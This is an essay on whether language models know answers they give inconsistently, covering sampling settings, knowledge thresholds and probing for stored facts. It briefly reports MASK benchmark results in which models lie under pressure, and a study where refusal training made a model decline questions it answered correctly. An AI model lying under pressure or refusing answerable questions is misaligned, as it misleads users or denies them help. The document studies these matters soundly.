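# Whether an AI knows an answer it gives in only some samples

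## Why a model answers the same question differently

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question. Suppose someone asks a model whether a patient may take a certain medicine with grapefruit juice, and the correct answer is no. They ask 100 times in identical words, each time in a fresh conversation, and the model answers "No" 60 times and "Yes" 40 times. Each complete reply is a *sample*, or *run*, and the share of correct replies, here 60 percent, is the *correct-answer rate*.

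Suppose a patient got one of the forty wrong replies, drank the juice and fell ill, and the patient's family says that the AI lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty for language models, uses an established philosophical definition of lying: making a statement that one knows or believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it as true. Under this definition, a speaker who says something false in ignorance has made a mistake rather than lied. The family's accusation therefore depends on what the model knew or believed. People usually assume that a model either knew the answer or did not, but a model that gives the right answer in three runs out of five does not fit either description very well.

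In their benchmark, Ren and colleagues test what a model believes with neutral prompts, which give it no reason to misstate the fact. They ask for the fact three times, and for yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief", and nothing the model then says on the matter counts as a lie. If the test used only the three direct questions and required all three answers to agree, the grapefruit model, which answers correctly 60 percent of the time, would give three correct answers in about 22 percent of tests ($0.6^3$), three wrong ones in about 6 percent, and conflicting answers in the remaining 72 percent. The same model could therefore be recorded as having a true belief, a false belief or no belief, depending on which answers were sampled. A model that answered correctly 95 percent of the time would give three correct answers in about 86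 percent of tests.

### How a model produces an answer

The variation starts with how the software builds a reply, which Keeling and Street (2024) describe in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. A model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the next step, called *sampling*, the software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. It appends the token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network for the next pick. After the question "Who directed Fight Club?" the first pick might be "David" and the second "Fincher".

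A model often assigns probability to more than one answer because of how it is trained. The network predicts the next token in many texts, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to bring the predicted probabilities closer to the token that actually came next. If old leaflets permit the juice and new ones forbid it, the predictions with the smallest average error divide the probability between the two answers. The probability can also be divided because the texts rarely cover the question. Which of these caused a 60–40 split cannot be determined from the rate alone.

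Under *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the most probable next token, without any random choice. *Top-p* sampling still draws at random, but only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen figure p. In an example from Google's developer documentation, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If p is 0.5, only A or B can come next.

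Top-p can change how often a model answers correctly. With p at 0.9, the grapefruit model's 60–40 split stays the same, because neither answer reaches 0.9 alone. But if the network had put 95 percent on "No", top-p would keep only that token, and the model would score 100 percent instead of 95, even though the network's probabilities were the same.

### What temperature does to the rate

The best-known setting is *temperature*, written $T$. The software divides every logit by $T$ before converting the logits into probabilities, by a formula called the softmax:

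$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. Higher values flatten them, so unlikely tokens come up more often, and lower values sharpen them. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token, which is why engineers usually call greedy decoding "temperature 0", although the formula is undefined at $T = 0$.

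When a question has just two possible answers of one token each, the effect is easy to work out by hand. If the correct answer has probability $p$ at temperature 1, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and at temperature $T$ they become

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

A 60 percent rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. At temperature 2, the odds shrink to the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, which is a rate of 55 percent. At temperature 0.5, they grow to 1.5 squared, or 2.25, which is a rate of 69 percent. At temperature 0.2, they grow to 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, which is a rate of 88 percent.

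| Rate at temperature 1 | At 2 | At 0.5 | At 0.2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| 95% | 81% | 99.7% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 40% | 45% | 31% | 12% | 0% |

The network has the same parameters across each row, so "The model answers this correctly 60 percent of the time" is incomplete without the settings. Greedy decoding would turn both 60 and 95 percent into 100 percent, and 40 percent into 0. People disagree about whether any one temperature is right for judging knowledge, and the dispute is mainly among those who think knowledge comes in degrees.

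The effect of lowering the temperature also depends on the number of competing answers. Keeling and Street imagine a model that, asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club*, names David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. If each name were a single token, the correct answer's share would rise to 46 percent at a temperature of 0.5, 62 percent at 0.2 and 100 percent under greedy decoding. A 40 percent rate fell to zero in the table, but here the errors are split between two names, so the correct answer is the most likely one even with less than half the probability.

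The formula is only a rough guide for real answers, which are longer than one token. It applies to each token separately, whereas the correct-answer rate counts whole replies, and a correct reply can begin in several ways. Suppose the grapefruit model opens with "No" in 30 percent of runs, "Avoid" in another 30 percent and "Yes" in 40 percent. The first two openings lead to correct advice, so the rate at temperature 1 is again 60 percent, but "Yes" is the most probable single token. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the rate, to 53 percent at 0.5, 32 percent at 0.2 and zero under greedy decoding. So a model that is right 60 percent of the time at temperature 1 could be either always right or always wrong under greedy decoding.

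Each token also changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, so the most probable opening may lead to wrong answers more often than a less probable one does. To find how often full-length answers are correct at another temperature, one has to run the model at that temperature and count.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so a model using it should return the same text every time. Commercial services have not guaranteed this. Anthropic warned developers in its 2025 programming reference that results at temperature 0 would not be fully deterministic. Some services also accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws in advance, but Google Cloud describes the resulting repeatability as a best effort, not a guarantee.

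In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect and traced its cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

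The same prompt can produce slightly different logits when a user sends it twice, because of rounding and changes in the number of other people using the service. Computers store numbers like these to a limited precision and round as they go, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip breaks up its long sums, which can change the rounding.

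Thinking Machines Lab found that a server running a language model ordinarily returns exactly the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests. The unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed for differing replies, therefore isn't the cause. The lab then rewrote the routines to add numbers in one fixed order at any batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built on this work in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, so anyone who runs a model on their own machines can make it repeat its replies exactly.

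This variation often has very little effect on a correct-answer rate. Rounding errors are tiny and can change a greedy choice only where the two leading tokens are almost tied. In the two-answer example, with "No" at 60 percent and "Yes" at 40, no such error would change the answer. Texts can also differ in wording without disagreeing on the facts. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. Reading the experiment's 80 texts as 80 degrees of uncertainty about Feynman would be a serious mistake.

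Long replies are more likely to vary because they contain many near-ties, and one early change alters everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that responses differed significantly when the batch size or the number or version of processors changed. The problem was worst in models that reason before answering, where small rounding differences in early tokens led to different lines of reasoning and affected accuracy, even under greedy decoding.

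### Who can still set the temperature

Experimenters can no longer choose the temperature for most of the leading commercial models of late 2026, though much of the research on repeated sampling assumes that they do.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p from every request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users of those two models cannot set a temperature at all. The restriction predates GPT-6. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who had requested a temperature of 0.1 posted the resulting error message, according to which only the default value of 1 was allowed.

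Anthropic also restricts sampling settings on some models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, which limits the draw to a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Some values produce an error. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the settings can also produce errors on the small Claude Haiku 5.5, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts values other than the default.

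On 21 July, Google (2026) declared the same three settings deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), the service ignores custom values for these settings in two models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out in a blog post that a request with a custom value still succeeds, so a developer may not notice that the setting has stopped working. Google plans to have later generations return an error instead. Until then, an expert could request temperature 0 from Gemini 3.6 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, receive 100 replies, and report a "temperature 0" rate without knowing that the service had ignored the setting.

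Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can set the temperature and read the token probabilities directly. OpenAI's guide also rules out requests for those probabilities when reasoning is on. An outsider who wants to know how often GPT-6 Astra answers a question correctly therefore has to ask it many times and count the correct answers. This gives an estimate of the true rate under whatever settings OpenAI applies.

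That matters less in a dispute than in a laboratory. The family in the grapefruit case wants to know about a reply the service gave, so the service's own settings are the relevant ones, provided the company has not changed them or the model since. A useful record of a rate would include the model version, the full prompt with any hidden instructions from the operator, the date, and every setting the tester could choose.

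### Models that reason first

One of those settings is the amount of reasoning. A *reasoning model* writes out a chain of thought before its final answer, and the software draws the tokens of that chain by the same lottery. The correct-answer rate then averages over all the chains that the model might have written:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{correct} \mid r)$$

where $r$ stands for one complete chain of reasoning, $P(r)$ for the probability that the model writes it, and the last term for the probability of a correct answer once it has done so.

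A model that answers "No" in 60 percent of samples can arrive at that rate differently depending on whether it reasons first. If it answers at once, it might give "No" a 60 percent probability at the token that decides the answer. If it reasons first, that token may be close to certain in every run. Perhaps 60 chains out of 100 reach a warning about the juice and end in a confident "No", while the other 40 go wrong early and end in an equally confident "Yes". Sharpening the probabilities of the last token would then change almost nothing, because the runs diverged by chance hundreds of tokens earlier. The wrong replies would also show no sign of the uncertainty that appears across the 100 runs.

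Developers can now control the length of a model's reasoning more easily than its randomness. GPT-6.1 Sol has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. Claude Fable 5.2 also has five, with high as the default, and its users cannot turn reasoning off. The rate at which a model gives an answer at low effort may not hold at high effort, partly because reasoning can help it recall a fact that it misses when it answers immediately.

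### Three readings of the same rate

Three views compete over what all this implies for the question of knowledge:

- A model knows an answer if it gives that answer often enough under suitable conditions, so a rate of 95 percent may amount to knowledge where 60 percent does not.
- A model knows a fact if its network has stored it, and since sampling can hide a stored fact, a model may know the answer even when many of its replies are wrong.
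- Knowledge, or at least the confidence on which it rests, comes in degrees, so a rate of 60 percent points to a middling degree of it, and the demand for a yes or a no is a mistake.

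## The view that a model knows what it answers correctly often enough

On the first of the three readings, a model knows an answer if its correct-answer rate under suitable conditions reaches a set level, the *knowledge threshold*. Teachers judge pupils in much the same way. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has learned the capital of Peru may ask more than once, since a single answer could be a slip or a lucky guess, and concludes that the pupil has learned it if the record is good enough.

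The practical case for this view is strong. Anyone who can send a model questions can count the correct answers, so the test works on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, whose parameters outsiders cannot inspect. Experts on opposite sides of a dispute can both run it and compare their counts. The test also gives a yes or a no, which the family's accusation in the grapefruit case requires. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) rely on behaviour for the same reason in *Alignment for Honesty*. Because a model's internal workings are hard to understand, they approximate what it knows by how accurately it responds.

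Another argument for this view is that a model should be judged by the same standard as a person unless there is a reason to treat them differently. A pharmacist who answered the grapefruit question correctly 95 times out of 100 would know the answer, and most people would consider the other five replies slips.

"Suitable conditions" must include a neutral prompt. If a juice company had instructed the model to recommend grapefruit, a low rate of correct answers might reflect obedience rather than ignorance. Yang and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that models, unless specially prompted or trained, generally do not give wrong information when they know the right answer. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose of training models to admit ignorance. But in a dispute about whether a model lied, it would assume the answer, so a tester has to measure the rate with neutral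 prompts and then compare it with the disputed reply.

### Belief as confidence above a line

Philosophers have long discussed a similar idea about human belief. In the early 1990s Richard Foley named it the *Lockean thesis*, after remarks in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. In the notation of *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025), it is rational to believe a proposition $\varphi$ provided that its probability exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

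$$P(\varphi) > \lambda$$

Here $P$ stands for a person's own degrees of confidence. Foley also held the stronger view that belief is just confidence above a threshold. Only the stronger view would help in the grapefruit case, because the family needs to establish what the model believed, whether or not the belief was rational.

Applying it to a model requires treating the correct-answer rate as a measure of confidence, which is open to challenge. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's probabilities "concern the next token, not the strength of belief". It finds that two simple ways of converting them into a degree of confidence in a proposition generally give too low a figure. The grapefruit model shows how this might happen. Its correct replies are split between those that open with "No" and those that open with "Avoid", so neither opening has a probability above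 0.3, though 60 percent of replies are correct. Counting whole replies avoids that error, but it does not prove that the resulting 60 percent is a degree of confidence.

Another problem with a threshold below certainty is that someone can believe each of several claims without believing them all together. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and someone has a confidence of 0.95 in each of three unrelated claims. They believe each claim, but their confidence that all three are true is $0.95^3$, or about 0.86, which is below the threshold. The lottery problem is the best-known case of this kind. The same problem arises when a model's reply contains several facts. If a model writes a leaflet with ten independent statements and gets each right in 95 percent of runs, it gets all ten right in only about 60 percent. By a 90 percent standard, it may then know each statement without knowing that the leaflet is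 correct, so an accusation has to name the particular statement that the model supposedly knew to be false.

Belief is also only part of knowledge on most accounts. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, take five definitions from philosophy and work out what each would require of a language model. The simplest, from Crispin Sartwell, defines knowledge as true belief. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing a proposition when its confidence in that proposition is high compared with the alternatives. A rule that counts correct answers tests for something close to true belief, since the count is high only when the answer is true and the model favours it over the alternatives.

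Sartwell adds that a belief must fit with the rest of what one believes, and counting answers to a single question cannot show whether it does. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model did not meet Sartwell's definition even though its first answer was correct.

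One of the other definitions requires a justification for the belief, another requires that the belief result from aiming at the truth, and a third requires that it lead to further correct predictions. The last, from Timothy Williamson, treats knowledge as a basic notion that cannot be broken down into belief plus something else.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The survey described knowledge as true belief and left out the consistency requirement, which makes the definition close to what a threshold measures. Of the computer scientists, 52 percent agreed with that definition, while 49 percent of the philosophers disagreed. 34 percent of the computer scientists and 11 percent of the philosophers said that language models knew things at the time. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but better models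 do not settle the part of the disagreement that was about what the word "know" means.

### The lines researchers have drawn

Researchers who sort questions into "known" and "unknown" have put the line almost everywhere between one correct answer and a perfect record.

The most lenient rule comes from Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026). They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 and credited the model with "latent knowledge", meaning knowledge that greedy decoding may fail to bring out, if at least one sample was correct. Yang and colleagues drew ten samples at the same temperature and counted a question as known if at least one was correct. In *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), Fang and Tang generated seven answers, one of them by greedy decoding, and required one to be correct.

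Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as known if the model passed each of four questions about it. They drew eight samples per question at a temperature of 1, and the model passed if more than half of the gradable ones were correct. They call this a "natural majority threshold". Two of the questions reversed the direction of the source text. For example, a model might have to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) as well as the club where Oasis first played. They used a weaker test to decide whether a model had stored the fact at all.

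At the strict end, *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counted a model as knowing an answer only if all ten of its sampled answers were correct. By that standard, Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta, knew the answers to 45 percent of the trivia test questions.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, drew several lines instead of one. They put each question to a version of Google's PaLM 2 in ten different prompts, each of which began with four worked examples of similar questions. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, and then sorted the questions into four groups:

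| Group | Greedy answers over ten prompts | Samples at 0.5 | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not considered | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not considered | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

Other researchers have used these groups, sometimes with changes. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps all four groups, uses 20 prompts, and reports 47 percent of its facts as highly known and 16 percent as unknown. These shares can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the later paper included only kinds of fact for which more than 30 percent were highly known. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reduces the groups to three, with "maybe known" covering everything between no correct answers and all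 correct answers, so facts answered correctly 60 percent and 95 percent of the time would both normally fall in that group.

The groups do not translate into a correct-answer rate for one prompt, because much of the variation Gekhman and colleagues measured came from changing the worked examples. Even without that variation, a question with a sampled rate of 60 percent could fall into different groups, since its greedy answers could still be always right or always wrong. The grapefruit question would count as highly known if they were always right and as weakly known if they were always wrong.

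### The same model under each rule

For rules that count repeated answers to one question, the chance that a model passes can be calculated from its true rate of correct answers. The figures below assume that runs are independent and equally likely to be correct. They cover only one of the four questions in the rule of Calderon and colleagues. For the belief check of Ren and colleagues, they cover only the three direct questions and assume a single rival answer.

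| Rule | Used by | Passes at a true rate of 60% | Passes at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 correct in 50 | Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| At least 1 correct in 10 | Yang and colleagues | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| More than half of 8 correct | Calderon and colleagues | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| All 10 correct | Cheng and colleagues | 0.6% | 60% |
| Three answers agree, right or wrong | Ren and colleagues | 28% | 86% |

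The grapefruit model would almost always count as knowing the answer under the first two rules, and almost never under the rule of ten in ten. Its true rate of 60 percent is clearly above half, but it would pass the majority rule not much more than half the time, because eight samples are too few to measure that rate well. With 100 samples, it would pass the same rule about 97 percent of the time. If the true rate were 60 percent on all four of Calderon's questions, the model would get a majority on every one in only about 12 percent of tests with eight samples per question.

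A rule that demands a perfect record becomes harder to pass as the number of samples increases. A model with a true rate of 95 percent has a 60 percent chance of getting ten in ten, but only an 8 percent chance of getting 50 in 50. If the rule asks for just one correct answer, more samples make it easier to pass. A model that is right in 1 percent of runs has about a 10 percent chance of at least one correct answer in ten runs, and a 39 percent chance in 50. Under either kind of rule, the verdict depends partly on how many samples the tester takes. A threshold meant to describe the model should therefore be set on the true rate, at 90 percent for example, and confidence intervals should be used to determine how many samples it takes to show that a model is above it.

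The table also doesn't account for guessing. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed at random would pass the one-in-ten rule 99.9 percent of the time and the majority-of-eight rule 36 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues noticed the same problem with multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing picks the right option out of four a quarter of the time. A 60 percent rate on the grapefruit question is only ten points above chance. The same rate on who directed *Fight Club* would be much stronger evidence, because a model with no information would have thousands of names to choose from.

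### What the belief check counts as a lie

Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row, which uses the check from Ren and colleagues, measures whether a model's answers agree, not whether they are true. A model that gave the same wrong answer three times would therefore count as honest if it repeated the error under pressure. If a model's rate were the same on the two indirect questions as on the direct ones, a model with a 60 percent rate would give five agreeing answers only 9 percent of the time, and one with a 95 percent rate would do so 77 percent of the time.

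Recording "no belief" when the answers conflict makes false accusations of lying less common but does not prevent them. Suppose pressure has no effect on the grapefruit model, which still answers "No" in 60 percent of runs. With only the three direct questions, a true belief would be recorded in 22 percent of tests and a false one in 6 percent. The next reply would by chance contradict 40 percent of the true beliefs and 60 percent of the false ones, so about 12 percent of all tests would count as lies even though nothing had influenced the model to misstate the fact. With all five questions, the figure would be about 4 percent. It would also be about 4 percent for a model with a 95 percent rate, which gives matching answers far more often but contradicts itself less.

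Those figures are well below the lying rates Ren and colleagues measured, which ranged from 27 to 63 percent for ten leading models of early 2025, so chance cannot explain most of their result. But chance could easily explain a single contradiction, and the family in the grapefruit case is complaining about a single reply.

### Whether the line is arbitrary

The obvious objection to all these rules is that their thresholds are arbitrary. The grapefruit model is the same in the second and fourth rows of the table, yet it knows the answer under one rule and almost certainly does not under the other. The researchers' own explanations support the objection. Cheng and colleagues call their threshold a hyperparameter, a setting that an experimenter fixes before training, and set it at ten in ten "for the sake of simplicity". Yang and colleagues describe their method of finding the boundary of a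 model's knowledge as "far from perfect". Both teams needed labels to train models to answer some questions and decline others.

Foley considered a similar complaint about belief and replied that the difficulty of finding a precise threshold only shows that talk of belief is vague. People disagree about exactly how tall a tall person is, but nobody concludes that there are no tall people. Shaffer (2018) accepts that this reply protects the Lockean thesis itself, but argues that the worry remains a substantive objection to the further claim that belief just is confidence above a threshold. If that claim is true, it seems fair to ask where the threshold is.

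Foley's reply works well for clear cases. A model that is right in 99.9 percent of runs would meet any sensible threshold, and one that names the right director once in 1,000 runs would fail almost all of them. A rate of 95 percent on a neutral prompt is probably also a clear case for most purposes. But vagueness leaves a case like a 60 percent rate undecided, so the reply doesn't help an adjudicator decide it.

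A better defence is to show that the model behaves differently on questions on either side of the line. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi have some evidence of this for their very low line. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their code numbers, such as ataxia and HP:0001251. Before training, the model gave the right code for 2.8 percent of the terms under greedy decoding. Terms with at least one correct answer in 50 samples took an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn, while the rest took 11.4. By the end, the model had learned 98 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second.

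One correct answer in 50 could be strong evidence of knowledge here because the codes are hard to guess. The catalogue has 18,961 entries, so each set of 50 random picks would have about a 1 in 380 chance of including the right one. A model's guesses are not random, since it probably favours common codes, but a correct one is still unlikely to be luck. The same rule would be useless for the grapefruit question, where even a model that gave the wrong answer 95 percent of the time would pass in 92 percent of tests.

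But the evidence does not show that knowledge begins at one correct sample in 50. Among the terms that passed, those with at least 10 percent of samples correct took an average of 1.0 passes to learn, and those below 10 percent took 3.4. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar pattern. After one of their training runs, the model correctly answered 98 percent of the highly known test questions, 68 percent of the maybe known, 14 percent of the weakly known and 2 percent of the unknown. The groups clearly track something about the model, but it seems to vary gradually rather than change sharply at a threshold.

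A single threshold also discards information about how often the model answers correctly. Yang and colleagues compared ways of training a model to admit ignorance, scoring each by how often the model declined questions it could not answer and how rarely it declined ones it could. The untrained model scored 50 out of 100. When they labelled questions only as known or unknown, the trained model scored 69. When they kept the same threshold but also taught the model to state its confidence, based on how many of ten samples were correct, it scored 74. When they trained it on all ten samples, with each wrong one replaced by an admission of ignorance, it scored 76. These results are about training, but they suggest that the difference between a 20 percent rate and a 90 percent rate is worth keeping even when both are above the threshold.

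### Setting the line by purpose

Defenders of a threshold can accept that the right number depends on the purpose. Some philosophers who hold the Lockean thesis allow the threshold to vary with the proposition and the context. People already seem to talk this way. They might say that someone knows a shop is open on Sundays well enough to walk there, but not well enough to send an ambulance there.

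For the decision whether to answer at all, the line can be derived from the costs. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a refusal costs $r$ and a wrong answer costs $w$. A model with a correct-answer rate of $p$ that answers will incur an average cost of $(1-p)w$, so answering is better than refusing when

$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{w}$$

Suppose one model answers a question correctly in 60 percent of samples and another in 95 percent. If a wrong answer is twice as bad as a refusal, the threshold for answering is 50 percent, and both models should answer. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent, and only the second model should answer. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent, and both should refuse. A ratio that high is plausible when a wrong answer may make a patient ill and a refusal only means a call to the pharmacist.

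Cheng and colleagues varied how often a model had to answer a question correctly for the question to count as known, from one time in ten to ten in ten. At each threshold, they trained Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse the questions labelled unknown. As the threshold rose, the model refused more often and answered fewer questions correctly, but more of its responses were "truthful", meaning either correct answers or justified refusals. The researchers conclude that a high threshold makes a model more truthful and a low one makes it more helpful. They also trained a version whose strictness users can adjust in the prompt, and recommend a strict setting where there is little tolerance for factual errors.

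Their result supports choosing a threshold to suit the purpose, but it doesn't show that the strictest threshold is the most accurate. A refusal counted as justified only if the question was labeled "unknown", and a higher threshold gives more questions that label. If the threshold were so high that every question was labeled unknown, a model that refused everything would score 100 percent for truthfulness. At the threshold of ten correct samples in ten, the trained model also refused some questions it had answered correctly in all ten samples, and these made up 19 percent of all the test questions.

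Setting the threshold by purpose is harder when the question is whether a model lied. A strict threshold protects a patient who is about to ask about grapefruit, because it makes the model refuse unless it is very reliable. Once the model has given a wrong answer, though, the strict threshold protects the company. If a model must be right 99 percent of the time to know a medical fact, then a model that was right 95 percent of the time did not know it, and its wrong reply cannot have been a knowing falsehood. Lies would therefore be harder to prove on more dangerous subjects, because the threshold for knowledge would be higher.

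A defender of thresholds can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for accusations of lying, based on the harm of wrongly finding a lie and the harm of missing one. Ren and colleagues in effect use different thresholds within their test. They record a belief only if every neutral answer agrees, but in a stricter version of the benchmark they run each pressure prompt ten times and count the model as lying if it lies even once. That change raised the measured lying rate from 45 to 63 percent for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and from 27 to 42 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

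With a separate threshold for each purpose, a model that answers correctly 95 percent of the time might know about grapefruit for the purpose of an accusation but not for the purpose of giving advice. That is coherent if "know" is short for "know well enough for this purpose". But then the family and the company could agree on how often the model answers correctly and still disagree about whether it knew, because they disagree about how reliable it had to be.

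## The view that the fact is stored and sampling hides it

On the second view, knowing a fact is different from producing it on demand, so a low correct-answer rate may show only that the model is bad at producing a fact it knows. The rate is therefore not the right thing to measure on this view, though the family and the company both accept it if they disagree only about how reliable the model had to be.

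In the *tip-of-the-tongue* state, a person cannot produce a name but recognises it as soon as someone else says it. Most of us would say that the person knew the name all along. Similarly, a language model can fail to give an answer because of one unlucky draw early in its reply. The grapefruit model may therefore have the warning stored in its network even though it omits it in 40 runs out of 100.

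The rate of correct answers alone cannot show that a model has stored the fact, since a model that hasn't could also answer correctly in 60 percent of samples. Researchers have looked for other evidence in the network's internal states and in tests that make recall easier.

### Ranking answers instead of counting them

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. They take every pair made up of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$ to a question $q$. The model's degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

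$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $S$ is the scoring method, and the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. When $K = 1$, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, which the researchers call perfect knowledge.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that the model will generate an answer, or that it will label the answer correct when asked to check it. An internal score can also use the *hidden states*, the numbers the network computes before its output. If an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than any external score, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

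One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, usually answered "BMW". The classifier that supplied the internal scores ranked the answers very differently:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |
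| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The generating probabilities rank the correct answer higher in three of them, so $K$ is 0.375. The internal scores rank it higher in all eight, so $K$ is 1.

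On the grapefruit question, ranking the answers can give a $K$ that doesn't reflect how often the replies are correct. Suppose each answer's score is the probability of generating it. If "No" and "Yes" are the only answers, $K$ is 1 whether 60 or 95 percent of replies are correct, because "No" scores higher than "Yes" in both cases. But if 60 percent are correct and those replies are split evenly between "No" and "Avoid", each has a probability of 0.3 and "Yes" has 0.4, so $K$ is 0.

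### Answers that never come out

The experiment tested three open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected a greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and added the true answer if it was missing. For the internal score, they trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts it into a probability that the answer is correct.

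The classifier gave a higher average $K$ than every external score, for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, equivalent to $K$ rising from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama, which implies about 50 percent for Mistral. It varies too much between models for the average to be used to correct another model's measured rate.

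Llama's gap was small mainly because Llama did well when asked to check answers. In all three models, checking ranked the answers better than the probability of generating them did. The checking test needs no trained classifier, and an expert could repeat it on a commercial service by showing the model each possible answer and asking whether it is correct.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9 percent of all questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it. The figure was 7.2 percent under a stricter test, which also required that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared and that the true answer had a probability below 1 percent. If ranking an answer first counts as knowing it, a model can know an answer that it gives in none of its 1,000 samples.

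### Facts a model can complete but not recall

Calderon and colleagues looked for stored facts without examining the network's internals, which let them test commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could reproduce each one in a context like the text it had learned from. In one task, the model continues a passage that stops just before the answer. For example, a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money names three founding members and stops where the bassist's name, Bobby Paterson, should come. The other task ends the same passage with a direct question. Calderon and colleagues call a fact *encoded* if the model is right more than half the time on at least one task, without reasoning first.

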